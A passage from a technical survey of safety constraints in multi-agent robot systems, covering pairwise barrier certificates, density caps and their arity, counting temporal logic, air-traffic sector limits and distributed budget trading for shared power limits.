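Adding the two inequalities gives back the original constraint, so the safety guarantee still holds. In the example, each robot brakes at 0.42 m/s². If their limits were 1.5 and 0.5 m/s² instead, the first would brake at 0.63 m/s² and the second at 0.21 m/s². Each robot now solves its own small program, whose only unknowns are the two components of its acceleration.

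The division rules out some safe choices, such as letting one robot brake for both, so the robots have to react earlier. Wang and colleagues simulated 20 robots that started on a circle and swapped places with those opposite. The robots crossed without a collision both with and without central coordination, but took longer without it. A relaxed version restores some of the lost freedom by letting the optimiser multiply γ by a factor of at least one, subject to a penalty. The barrier still cannot fall below zero, so the robots stay safe. In a simulation with two robots, the filter changed their inputs for 2.9 seconds with the relaxation, compared with 4.5 seconds without it.

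To apply its share of the constraint, a robot must know the other robot's relative position, relative velocity and braking limit. Its sensors can measure the first two, but usually not the braking limit. In their 2016 paper on mixed teams, Wang and colleagues divide the terms of the constraint differently and prove that an estimate of the limit is then enough, as long as neither robot overestimates the other's limit. Each robot starts with a low estimate and raises it when it observes the other accelerating harder than that.

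The two robots can also use different values of γ. The pair then remains safe and behaves as if it used a weighted average of the two values. In simulation, the robot with the larger γ kept its course while the other went around it. A designer could use this to give some robots priority.

The physical experiments used small teams, with task controllers that sent the robots towards one another. In the 2016 experiment, three Khepera III robots exchanged places with a larger Magellan Pro. The Kheperas can accelerate at 2 m/s² and the Magellan at 0.5 m/s², so a Khepera's share in a pair with the Magellan is 80%. The Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan kept going. In 2017, Wang and colleagues had eight Kheperas swap places in a confined space and led five in formation past fixed obstacles, again without collisions. These runs show that the method works on real hardware, but they are too few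 to measure how often sensing errors or delays would make it fail.

The guarantee also doesn't cover finishing the task. Two robots with opposite goals may stop face to face and stay there, never reaching their goals even though they don't collide. Wang and colleagues treat a robot as deadlocked when it is stationary although its planned input is not zero. The robot then adds a push to its left. Since all robots follow the same rule, the two circle each other clockwise and get past.

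### The number of constraints

A team of n robots has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 45 constraints for 10 robots and 4,950 for 100. Most of them concern robots that are too far apart to collide soon. Wang and colleagues calculate a radius beyond which a robot can ignore the others. For identical robots with acceleration limit a and top speed v, it is

D_N = D_s + (∛(4a/γ) + 2v)²/(4a).

Beyond this distance, the pair satisfies its constraint even if both robots are moving towards each other at top speed and maximum acceleration, so ignoring the pair does not reduce safety.

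With a = 1 m/s², v = 1 m/s, D_s = 0.5 m and γ = 1, the radius is 3.7 m. If 100 robots are spread at random over a 50 m by 50 m hall, fewer than 90 of the 4,950 pairs are within range on average. Raising γ to 10 cuts the radius to 2.4 m, but the robots then brake later and harder. The radius cannot fall below 1.5 m, which is the required distance plus the distance two robots need to brake from top speed.

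In a dense crowd, the required separation limits how many neighbours fit within the radius. Comparing the areas of circles of radius D_s/2 gives a valid upper bound of (2D_N/D_s + 1)² − 1. The maximum given by Wang and colleagues, D_N²/D_s² rounded up, is too low. If D_N equals D_s, their formula allows one neighbour, but six robots can stand around a seventh at exactly that distance. Their conclusion still holds because the valid bound does not depend on team size either.

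They measured the computing time per update on a laptop, using the limited radius in both schemes:

| Robots | Pairs in the team | One program for the team (ms) | One program per robot (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 28.8 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 238.3 | 8.1 |

Some pairwise properties do not let a robot ignore distant robots. For example, if every two robots must stay within 30 m of each other, the pairs farthest apart are the closest to breaking the rule.

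Recent work tries to remove duplicated effort among the pairs that remain. In many decentralised schemes, both agents enforce the full constraint, each guessing what the other will do. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, instead assign each constraint to at least one of the two agents. They calculate how much each agent would have to change its planned input to meet the constraint alone, then use an integer program to find the assignment with the smallest total change. As formulated, the program does not link different pairs, so the best solution gives each constraint to the agent that needs the smaller change.

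In their simulation of 100 agents, the last one reached its goal after 7.5 seconds, compared with 22.6 seconds when both agents in each pair enforced the constraint. The simulation ignored limits on the control input. The comparison also left out the proportional division by Wang and colleagues, so it does not show how much the assignment would add to that method. The safety proof requires that the responsible agent never underestimates how hard the other accelerates towards it. If it assumes no acceleration and the other does accelerate towards it, the guarantee no longer holds.

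### Frameworks limited to one and two agents

Some general safety frameworks accept only constraints on one or two agents, so they cannot express a rule that constrains three or more agents jointly, such as the warehouse's aisle limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) presents one such framework, which extends the Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues. Simplex pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simpler baseline controller that is proven safe. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced one might cause a violation.

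In the distributed version, every agent has its own copy of all three parts. The decision module calculates how far each barrier could fall in one time step if the agents chose the worst possible inputs. If a barrier is below that worst-case drop, the agent switches to its baseline controller, which chooses the input that raises the barriers fastest, with the most weight on those nearest zero. A safety filter would instead stay as close as possible to the planned input. The agent switches back when every barrier exceeds a multiple of the worst-case drop, which prevents rapid alternation.

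The braking barrier expresses the constraints on pairs of agents, and each agent takes half of b_ij. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the team stays safe if all agents use the architecture and the team starts in a state where every agent and every neighbouring pair satisfies its barriers.

They tested it on a simulated flock of 15 agents that had to stay at least 2 units apart. The standard Reynolds flocking rules alone broke this limit several times before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the architecture, the flock had no violations and settled after about 18 seconds, and the agents spent 2.47% of the time under baseline control. Both runs began from the same configuration, so the comparison covers only one starting point. *Collision-Free 3D Flocking Using the Distributed Simplex Architecture*, by Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, reports a later test in which eight agents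 were guided past three box-shaped obstacles in three dimensions. Each obstacle added a constraint on a single agent, and baseline control took up 7.8% of the time.

The 2020 paper also applies the architecture to a small electricity grid, where the voltage at each inverter must stay within limits. Each limit constrains a single agent, but an inverter's voltage also depends on its neighbours' voltages. The theorem assumes that an agent's motion depends only on its own state and input, so it does not cover this example.

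Other methods keep the pairwise form under different conditions. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) adapts the certificates to uncertainty, and *HI-GVF* (2025) uses them to prevent collisions in a formation that a person helps to steer. MathWorks's software documentation includes an example that uses them to keep three robots more than 0.7 m apart.

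## Density caps and other limits on numbers

A limit on numbers sets a maximum or minimum for how many agents meet some condition at the same time. Examples are the warehouse's aisle rule and a rule that two guards must always be on duty. Each agent counts as one, whereas under a limit on total load, agents can contribute different amounts.

### The arity of a cap and of a minimum

The property "at most k of n agents are in the zone" has arity exactly k + 1, assuming that k is less than n, that every agent can stay outside, and that any k + 1 agents could physically be inside together.

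This follows from the earlier result that, for agents with an idle state, the arity equals the size of the largest minimal violation. Here, the idle state is being outside the zone. Every minimal violation of the cap consists of k + 1 agents in the zone, because removing any one of them leaves k, which the cap allows. The constraints require every group of k + 1 agents to have at least one member outside the zone.

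"At least m of n agents are in the zone" means that at most n − m are outside, so the same argument with inside and outside exchanged gives arity n − m + 1. For ten robots, "at least nine are on duty" is pairwise, because it only forbids two robots from being off duty together. "At least one is on duty" has arity ten.

The arity of a fixed cap stays the same as the team grows, but the arity of a fixed minimum increases. A cap of three has arity four in any team of more than three robots, while "at least two robots are on patrol" has arity nine in a team of ten and 99 in a team of 100. They differ because a cap is hereditary, whereas removing robots can break a minimum. The arity of a cap also grows with the team if the cap is stated as a percentage of the team.

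The number of constraints in the list for a cap is the number of groups of k + 1 agents:

| Robots | Cap | Arity | Constraints in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 45 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 210 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 3,921,225 |
| 100 | 10 | 11 | about 1.4 × 10^14 |

If each constraint involves at most k + 1 agents, choosing different predicates cannot shorten these lists. Suppose robots 1 to 4 are the only ones in an aisle with a cap of three. Any other group of at most four robots omits at least one of them, so that group's positions could also occur in a safe configuration. Only a constraint on exactly these four robots can rule out the violation. The same argument applies to every group of four, so each group needs its own constraint.

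A computer that checked a billion constraints a second would need about 39 hours to go through the last list once. But it can check the cap directly by counting the robots in the zone, which takes 100 position checks. High arity is therefore not an obstacle for a central computer that knows every position, though it is for a controller or monitor that sees only a few agents at a time.

### A cap on every disc

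A density cap has no fixed zone. It requires that no disc of radius r, wherever one draws it, holds more than k robots.

For k = 1, the rule is a minimum separation. Two robots fit in a disc of radius r exactly when they are at most 2r apart, so every two robots must be more than 2r apart.

For larger k, the rule has arity k + 1 if the team has more than k robots and enough room to spread out. A disc that breaks the rule contains at least k + 1 robots, and any k + 1 of them break it by themselves. If one of those k + 1 moves far away, the remaining k cannot break the rule by themselves. For example, with r = 1 m and k = 2, three robots at the corners of a triangle with 1.7 m sides violate the cap, because the triangle fits in a circle of radius 0.98 m. Without the third robot, any two of them would satisfy the cap, even side by side.

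Helly's theorem limits the arity of "the whole team fits inside a circle" to three, but it does not lower the arity of a density cap, which forbids any k + 1 robots from fitting inside the circle. A group of k + 1 robots fails to fit when at least one of its triples fails to fit, so the condition on each group joins constraints on triples with "or", and "or" can raise the arity.

A central computer only has to check discs of radius r that have two robots on their edge, because any disc of that radius holding two or more robots can slide, without losing any of them, until two lie on its edge. Each pair of robots lies on the edge of at most two such discs, so 100 robots require at most 9,900 discs.

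### One barrier instead of a list

For a fixed zone, a single function can replace the list of constraints. Let s_i be robot i's distance from the aisle entrance, measured along its path and negative once the robot is inside. A robot at the entrance counts as outside. At most k robots are in the aisle if and only if the (k + 1)-th smallest of these distances is at least zero, so this distance can serve as the barrier h.

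The same number comes out of the list. Each constraint requires at least one member of a group of k + 1 to be outside, which means that the largest distance in the group is at least zero. The barrier for all the constraints together is the minimum of these largest distances. In any group of k + 1 robots, the farthest member is at least as far out as the (k + 1)-th nearest robot of the team, because only k robots come before that one. The group of the k + 1 nearest robots attains this value. Therefore

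(k + 1)-th smallest s_i = minimum, over groups of k + 1 robots, of the largest s_i in the group.

For ten robots and a cap of three, sorting ten numbers replaces 210 comparisons.

This barrier, like the minimum of several barriers, has a corner where two robots tie for (k + 1)-th place, so it is not differentiable there.

As described earlier, Ong and colleagues avoid the corner by giving each robot its own inequality:

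s_i' ≥ −α(h + |s_i − h|).

For a robot farther out than the pivot h, the expression in brackets equals s_i, so the robot obeys its ordinary barrier condition. For a robot closer in, the expression grows with the distance between the robot and the pivot, so the robot has more freedom. With a cap of two and α(h) = 0.5h, five robots might have these limits:

| Robot | Distance from entrance (m) | Highest inward speed (m/s) |
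|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 (pivot) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In a safe configuration, the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive. Robots that set their speed directly can therefore satisfy every inequality by standing still. Vehicles that cannot stop, such as aeroplanes, need a separate check.

Their method describes the safe set exactly, but it can leave a place in the aisle unused. If the cap is two, one robot is in the aisle, and robots 2 and 3 approach at exactly the same distance from it, both have the same speed limit. They slow down together and never enter, although there is room for one. Any lead breaks this tie. If robot 2 is 0.4 m from the aisle, robot 3 is 0.6 m from it, and both drive as fast as the inequalities allow, the lead grows and robot 2 enters after 1.1 seconds. With a lead of 1 mm at the same distance,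 robot 2 would enter after 6.4 seconds.

Ong and colleagues simulated 11 agents patrolling two L-shaped regions, with at least four agents required in each region at all times. Each of these two minimums has arity eight. The quadratic program used 132 inequalities, one for each agent and each of the 12 boundary conditions that define the regions. A direct Boolean formulation would involve 5,448 combinations, by their count. The agents maintained both minimums throughout the run. *Steering with Contingencies*, a 2026 follow-up, lets the controller scale the extra freedom in the inequality so it can disregard constraints that do not currently matter.

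### What a smooth barrier costs

Mitsos, Haesaert and Liu (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Counting Tasks in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the sorted value with a smooth function that never exceeds it. They start from the fact that the m-th largest of n values equals the sum of the m largest minus the sum of the m − 1 largest. Each of these sums is a maximum over all subteams of the given size. For N numbers y_1, ..., y_N, the function

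τ ln(e^(y_1/τ) + ... + e^(y_N/τ))

is smooth and exceeds their maximum by at most τ ln N, where τ is a positive constant. Mitsos and colleagues put it in place of both maximums and subtract a constant, so that the result is a lower bound on the m-th largest value. The gap between them is at most

τ(ln C(n, m) + ln C(n, m − 1)),

where C(n, m) is the number of subteams of m agents. If the smooth function is nonnegative, at least m agents meet the condition, but some safe configurations now count as unsafe. The smooth function is thus an inner approximation.

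In the paper's numerical example, the third largest of four values is −0.2. The smooth version gives −1.672 with τ = 1, −0.326 with τ = 0.1 and −0.214 with τ = 0.01.

For the aisle rule, at least seven of ten robots must be outside, so the bracket is ln 120 + ln 210, or about 10.1. With τ = 1 cm, the barrier may be up to 10 cm too strict. Even when no two robots are close to a tie, the robots stop about τ ln 120, or 4.8 cm, before the entrance. For a cap of ten in a team of 100, the bracket is about 63, and keeping the error within about 10 cm requires τ = 1.6 mm. The constraint then shifts from one robot to another when they move a few millimetres, so the control inputs can change almost as abruptly as at the original corner.

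The sums run over every subteam, but a recursion makes them cheap to compute. Let Z_k be the sum of the exponential terms for all subteams of k agents among those processed so far. When agent i joins, with value h_i, each new subteam of size k consists of agent i and an old subteam of size k − 1. The update is therefore

new Z_k = Z_k + e^(h_i/τ) Z_(k−1).

The total work is proportional to n times the smaller of m and n − m + 1. In the paper's tests, with m at about 40% of the team, one evaluation of the barrier and its gradient took less than 10 milliseconds for 800 agents. With only 20 agents, listing the subteams was already too slow for real-time control.

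Each task then needs one constraint instead of one per agent, but this constraint involves the states and inputs of all n agents. The safety theorem also assumes that inputs are unbounded and that some agent's input can always change the barrier. In a simulated earthquake response by Mitsos and colleagues, at least five of 12 drones had to be in a standby area. After an aftershock, six had to fly to an emergency area, and the standby minimum fell to three. The program could then violate the standby minimum at a penalty, so only the emergency task kept its guarantee.

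### Replacing a cap with pairwise rules

A designer who has only pairwise tools can replace a cap with a stricter pairwise rule. One option is to keep the robots so far apart that too many cannot fit. Suppose that N robots are in a disc of radius R and every two are at least d apart. Circles of radius d/2 around the robots do not overlap, and they all lie in a circle of radius R + d/2. Comparing areas gives the packing bound

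N ≤ (2R/d + 1)².

To limit a disc of radius 5 m to 20 robots, the right-hand side must be below 21, so d must be more than 10/(√21 − 1), or about 2.8 m. For a density cap, every pair of robots must keep this distance everywhere; for a fixed zone, only pairs inside the zone must. In either case, two robots cannot pass 1 m apart in an otherwise empty disc, even though the limit of 20 would allow 18 more robots there.

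Part of this loss comes from the bound, but most of it is unavoidable. At a separation of 2.3 m, 21 robots fit, with 13 around the edge, seven on a circle of radius 2.68 m and one in the middle. The smallest separation that enforces the cap is therefore between 2.3 and 2.8 m. The bound is much looser for small caps. For a cap of one in the same disc, it gives 24 m, although any separation over 10 m is enough.

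Another option is to restrict which robots may be in the zone together, regardless of distance. For ten robots and a cap of three, a designer can divide the team into groups of four, three and three, and forbid any two members of the same group from being inside together. At most three robots can then be inside, one from each group. This rule allows 33 of the 45 pairs. By Turán's theorem in graph theory, any pairwise rule that allows more pairs must also allow some group of four.

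The rule keeps only 36 of the 120 ways to fill the aisle with three robots. With 100 robots and a cap of ten, splitting them into ten groups of ten still allows 91% of all pairs, but only about one in 1,700 of the possible sets of ten robots. Permits that robots can pass to one another would restore the missing combinations, but these permits are auxiliary variables, so the rule would no longer depend on the robots' physical states alone.

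### Counting temporal logic

Limits on numbers often form part of a longer task. For example, at most two robots may be on a bridge at once, and none may be on it until two robots have inspected both ends. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for such requirements, adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) extends it with counting propositions of the form [φ, m], which are true when at least m robots satisfy φ. "Always not [on the bridge, 3]" then means that there are never more than two robots on the bridge.

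They also give a rule for negation: in a team of N robots, "not [φ, m]" is the same as "[not φ, N + 1 − m]". The same exchange of inside and outside gives the arity of a minimum. In one of their examples, at least two and at most five robots must watch an area. For a team of ten, the minimum has arity nine and the cap has arity six, so the two together have arity nine.

The meaning of a formula depends on where the count appears. "Again and again, at least five robots are in region A" requires five robots to be there at the same time, while "At least five robots each visit region A again and again" can be true even if the robots never meet. The basic logic, cLTL, can express only the first type of requirement, because its counts are of robots at a single moment. The larger logic, cLTL+, can express both.

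Sahin and colleagues use an integer linear program to plan every robot's path before the robots start to move. A 0-1 variable records whether a robot satisfies a condition at a given time, so a counting proposition becomes a pair of inequalities on a sum, whatever m is. In ordinary temporal logic, the same proposition would need an "or" over all subteams of m robots. The planner also has to prevent collisions, and the number of collision constraints grows with the square of the team size. For this central planner, the pairwise rule therefore requires more computation than the cap.

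The main example has ten robots on a grid of 100 cells, with the bridge rules, regular visits to charging stations and gatherings of half the team in two regions. On a laptop, the planner took 992 seconds on average with the general encoding and 265 seconds with one designed for grids. Those plans assume that all robots move in step. Computing a plan that tolerates delays of up to two steps took 34,222 seconds (about nine and a half hours) with the general encoding and 324 seconds with the grid encoding. Real robots then carried out a delay-tolerant plan and met the specification without communicating.

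For identical robots and cLTL formulas, the planner can track the number of robots in each place instead of each robot's path. The size of the program then does not depend on the size of the team. Sahin and colleagues compared the two methods on random graphs, where half of the team had to settle in one part of the graph and a third had to gather repeatedly in each of three goal regions:

| Robots | Tracking numbers (s) | Tracking each robot (s) |
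|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.86 | 2.64 |
| 20 | 10.12 | 5.87 |
| 50 | 8.99 | 56.13 |
| 500 | 12.72 | no plan within 60 minutes |

These times reflect the hardware and solvers of 2018, but the advantage of tracking numbers of robots does not depend on either. Because the method discards the robots' identities, it cannot produce plans that tolerate delays.

Later work extends the idea to other settings. *Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) adds counting formulas to signal temporal logic, which describes continuous signals, and likewise avoids listing the subteams. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) treats identical agents whose movements are partly random. Mitsos and colleagues, who developed their smooth barrier for control during operation, point out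 that the cLTL planners work offline on discrete models.

### Separation and sector capacity in air traffic

Air traffic control uses both pairwise rules and limits on numbers. Controllers must keep every pair of aircraft apart, and traffic managers watch how many aircraft are in each sector, the block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles.

With a single radar near an airport, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires at least 3 miles between aircraft less than 40 miles from the antenna and at least 5 miles beyond that. Aircraft that are closer horizontally may instead be separated by altitude, for which the standard is 1,000 feet according to Flying's *Separation Standards*. The rule contains an "or", but it is still pairwise because both alternatives concern the same two aircraft.

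The FAA sets a Monitor Alert Parameter for each sector, which triggers an alert when the forecast number of aircraft reaches it. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) based this value on the average time that an aircraft spends in the sector: five aircraft for three minutes, ten for six minutes and 18 for 11 minutes or more. An example in a presentation at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2014) divides 360 seconds of flight time by 36 seconds to get ten aircraft, a result that local staff can then adjust. The same division, rounded to the nearest whole number, gives every value in the FAA table up to 11 minutes.

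A strict cap of 18 would have arity 19, and the separation minima allow far more than 18 aircraft. In a round sector with a radius of 25 miles, 81 aircraft can fly at a single altitude on a square grid with 5-mile spacing. By the packing bound, limiting the sector to 18 through separation alone would require about 15 miles between every two aircraft, whatever their altitudes. Conversely, a sector with only two aircraft satisfies the cap even if they are about to collide.

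The alert value is a warning to staff that the sector may not work efficiently, rather than a strict cap, and they can change it when weather or equipment problems make the traffic harder to handle. The flight-time table ignored how complex a sector's traffic was, so the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced it with a model of controller workload.

Sector capacity can also limit how many aircraft enter in a given period, which ICAO material describes as the normal definition. International Airport Review's *Greater focus on capacity as air traffic growth returns* gives a former value of 50 aircraft an hour for one of the busiest sectors in Belgian airspace. A snapshot of positions is not enough to check this limit, but if each aircraft's state includes the time since it entered the sector, the limit becomes an ordinary cap, with arity 51, on the number that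 entered within the last hour.

An hourly limit still allows many aircraft to arrive at once. If aircraft enter a sector at 50 an hour and stay for 12 minutes each, the sector holds ten on average but can hold far more after a burst. Traffic managers therefore also use occupancy counts. As *Occupancy Peak Estimation from Sector Geometry* explains, they usually calculate these every minute and consider reducing traffic when the count exceeds a peak threshold. EUROCONTROL's *Hourly Entry Count versus Ocupancy Count Relationship* proposes separate peak and sustained occupancy values for each sector.

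The two kinds of rule also work on different time scales. Controllers maintain separation continuously, while the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* recommends that the alert system look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. This leaves time to reroute or delay flights before they reach the sector.

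## Limits on total load

A limit on total load has the form l_1 + ... + l_n ≤ C, where l_i is agent i's load and C is the capacity. Examples are limits on the power a group of chargers draws, the weight on a bridge and the traffic on a network link. Many such loads vary continuously.

### The arity of a sum

Suppose each load can take any value from zero to some positive maximum, and C is greater than zero. If the maximums add up to more than C, the limit has arity n. Otherwise, no configuration breaks the limit, so it needs no constraint.

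An agent that draws nothing is idle, so the arity equals the size of the largest minimal violation. To show that the arity is n, we therefore only need an overload that ends when any one of the n agents stops drawing. We start with every agent at its maximum and scale all the loads down by the same factor until they total exactly C. Every load is still positive, so we can scale them back up slightly to make the total exceed C by less than the smallest load. If any one agent then stops drawing, the others total less than C.

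For example, suppose ten chargers that can each draw up to 11 kW share a 50 kW supply. Any four chargers draw at most 44 kW, so a 50 kW limit on every group of four or fewer has no effect. If every group of five stays within 50 kW, the total can still reach 100 kW, with each charger at 10 kW. Even if every group of nine stays within 50 kW, the total can reach 55.6 kW, with each charger at about 5.56 kW.

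All-or-nothing loads have a lower arity. If each charger is either off or drawing 11 kW, four draw 44 kW and five draw 55 kW, so the 50 kW limit allows at most four chargers on at once and has arity five. When the loads differ in size, the arity is the size of the largest minimal violation. Suppose five chargers draw 11 kW when on and the other five draw 3.7 kW. The five small ones and three large ones together draw 51.5 kW, and switching off any of these eight ends the overload. Any nine chargers would still exceed 50 kW after one of the small ones switched off, so they are not a minimal violation, and the arity is eight.

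### One barrier and one control constraint

For continuous loads, the natural barrier is the remaining margin,

h = C − (l_1 + ... + l_n).

Suppose that the controller sets the rate u_i at which each load changes. Then h' = −(u_1 + ... + u_n), and with α(h) = ah the barrier condition becomes

u_1 + ... + u_n ≤ ah.

This is a single linear constraint on the inputs of all n agents. In a safe configuration, ah is never negative, so the agents can always satisfy the constraint by holding their loads steady. If the planned rates violate the constraint, the safety filter lowers them all by the same amount. Suppose ten chargers draw 4 kW each, which leaves a margin of 10 kW. With a = 0.1 per second, the total load may rise by at most 1 kW per second. If the planned rate for each charger is 0.2 kW per second, the total would rise by 2 kW per second, so the filter halves each rate.

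The chargers can also divide this constraint among themselves if a meter on the supply cable broadcasts h. Each one then obeys

u_i ≤ ah/n,

and adding these n inequalities gives back the original constraint. A charger needs to know the margin and the number of chargers, but not the other chargers' loads.

The division makes chargers slower to increase their power, because a charger cannot use shares that others do not need. If nine chargers stay idle, the tenth takes 25 seconds to reach 11 kW under the divided rule, compared with 2.5 seconds under the original one. The divided rule still lets one car reach full power when the others leave enough margin.

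Between broadcasts, the chargers work with an old value of h. If a broadcast arrives every T seconds and the chargers keep their rates constant in between, the total rises by at most ahT, so the limit holds as long as aT ≤ 1. With a = 0.1 per second, broadcasts can be up to ten seconds apart. A charger that misses a broadcast must stop raising its load, because the others may already have used up the margin.

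### Fixed budgets

The simplest inner approximation gives each agent a fixed budget of C/n, or 5 kW in the charger example, and needs no communication. If every agent stays within its budget, the total cannot exceed C, so constraints on single agents enforce a limit of arity n.

These budgets rule out many safe combinations of loads. If C is the only upper limit on the loads, the safe set is a simplex of volume C^n/n!, and the budgets allow only a box of volume (C/n)^n inside it, which is a fraction n!/n^n of the safe set. Unequal budgets with the same sum would allow even less, because the product of n positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

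A pairwise rule does somewhat better. It limits the combined draw of any two agents to 2C/n, or 10 kW per pair of chargers. Summing this limit over all pairs shows that the total is at most C. One charger may draw 7 kW if each of the others stays at or below 3 kW. At most one agent can exceed C/n under this rule. Integrating over the size of that excess shows that the rule keeps exactly twice the volume that equal budgets keep.

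| Agents | Kept by equal budgets | Kept by the pairwise rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 22% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 0.073% |
| 20 | 0.0000023% | 0.0000046% |

For the actual chargers, the 11 kW maximum makes the safe set smaller, and equal budgets keep about 0.12% of it. These percentages exaggerate the practical loss, because volume shrinks quickly in ten dimensions. Lowering the limit on the total from 50 to 45 kW would remove 65% of the original simplex. When all ten cars want to charge, equal budgets still let them use the full 50 kW. The loss matters most when demand is uneven. A car charging alone gets 5 kW from a supply that could safely give it 11 kW.

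### Trading budgets in pairs

Agents can recover the lost configurations by trading. If charger 1 needs 11 kW while chargers 2 and 3 are idle, two trades are enough:

| Step | Budget 1 (kW) | Budget 2 (kW) | Budget 3 (kW) | Other seven (kW) | Total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| Charger 2 gives 5 kW | 10 | 0 | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| Charger 3 gives 1 kW | 11 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 50 |

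In each trade, the donor gives only budget it is not using, and it lowers its budget before the recipient raises its draw. The two budgets change by opposite amounts, so the total stays the same. If the budgets add up to at most C at the start and every agent stays within its own, the limit holds after any number of trades.

The arity result still holds, because "the budgets add up to at most C" is itself a condition on all n agents, and no pair can check it. A pair can only ensure that its own trades don't raise the total. If someone mistakenly sets the initial budgets to 6 kW each, they add up to 60 kW, and every correct trade leaves the total at 60 kW.

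Trading budget lets the agents reach every safe configuration. For any loads that total at most C, each agent's budget can be its load plus an equal share of the remainder. If the communication network is connected, agents can pass budget through others to any agent. But they still need a rule for who gives budget to whom.

### A distributed algorithm that keeps the limit

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide such a rule in *A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm*. It extends a 2021 method by Tan and Dimarogonas from one constraint to several. Each constraint must be a sum of terms, one per agent, with each term linear in that agent's input.

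The charger constraint has this form because the margin is itself a sum. Charger i can calculate its own part, a(C/n − l_i), from its own load, so the algorithm does not need a meter. Each charger also stores an auxiliary variable y_i, which can start at any value, and obeys

u_i + Σ(y_i − y_j) ≤ a(C/n − l_i),

where the sum runs over its neighbours j in the communication network. In terms of budgets, this is the ordinary barrier condition u_i ≤ a(B_i − l_i) with

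B_i = C/n − Σ(y_i − y_j)/a.

The difference (y_i − y_j)/a is thus the amount of budget that charger i has passed to charger j.

The agents repeat four steps:

1. Each agent sends y_i to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It chooses the input closest to its planned one that satisfies its own inequality. This calculation also yields a Lagrange multiplier c_i, which measures how much the agent would gain from a slightly larger share.
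3. It exchanges c_i with its neighbours.
4. It changes y_i at the rate −k_0 Σ(c_i − c_j), where k_0 is a positive constant.

For a charger, c_i is the amount by which it had to cut its planned rate. If charger 1 cuts its rate by 0.3 kW per second and its neighbour, charger 2, cuts by 0.1, y_1 falls relative to y_2 and budget moves to charger 1. Budget stops moving when all the cuts are equal, which is also the solution a central safety filter would choose.

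The limit holds even before the algorithm reaches this solution. When we add all the agents' inequalities, every y_i − y_j from agent i cancels a y_j − y_i from agent j, and the original constraint remains. This works for any values of y, so bad initial values make the inputs less efficient but not unsafe. If a charger's budget falls below its current load, the charger has to reduce its draw, but the total stays within the limit throughout.

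The proof assumes that every agent can always satisfy its own inequality, whatever the values of y. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can restrict the method. For example, a charger's load cannot fall below zero, so a charger with a negative budget cannot satisfy its inequality. A practical version would have to block trades that take a budget below zero.

They tested the algorithm in two simulations with nine agents. In the first, the agents shared three resources, and total supply had to cover total demand for each one. The three constraints held at every step while the cost fell towards its optimum. In the second, nine robots moved from one formation to another under two limits on sums of their coordinates, both of which loosened over time. The comparison included four controllers:

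| Controller | Both limits held? | Change to the planned inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Planned inputs only | no | none |
| Central safety filter | yes | smallest possible |
| Distributed algorithm | yes | much less than with a fixed split |
| Fixed split (all y_i = 0) | yes | largest |

All four controllers completed the formation. The simulated robots could choose any velocity, so the runs did not test what happens when an agent cannot satisfy its share.

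Real controllers update in discrete steps. *Achieving violation-free distributed optimization under coupling constraints* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) develops a counterpart for this case. Its intermediate solutions also respect the limit, so the agents can stop at any step and use the current one. Liu and colleagues point out that most earlier distributed methods satisfy such constraints only as the number of steps goes to infinity. Chargers that applied the intermediate results of those methods could overload the supply.

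### Lost messages

If a link fails in both directions, the two agents it connects skip a trade, and the total load stays constant at every step. *Distributed Allocation and Resource Scheduling Algorithms Resilient to Link Failure* (Doostmohammadian and Pequito, 2025) proves this for an algorithm in which neighbours compare marginal costs and shift load towards the agent with the lower one. The same amount leaves one agent and reaches the other, so removing the link removes both changes. The network may split temporarily, as long as the links that work during each time window of some fixed length together connect all the agents. Delays do not change the total either, provided both agents use the same time-stamped values.

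This proof requires the two changes to match, so it does not cover a message that reaches only one side. The algorithm of Tan and colleagues, which assumes synchronous exchange, has the same gap. Suppose charger 1 lowers y_1 to take 2 kW of budget from charger 2, but the message with the new value gets lost. Both chargers' budgets now include the 2 kW, because charger 2 still uses the old value, and the budgets of all the chargers add up to 52 kW.

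Numbered one-way transfers would avoid this problem. The donor lowers its own budget before sending the amount, and the recipient adds each numbered transfer only once. A lost message leaves some budget unused but cannot cause an overload. Such transfers would help less with the power generators that Doostmohammadian and Pequito consider, because the generators' output must equal demand exactly and a missing transfer would leave a shortage.

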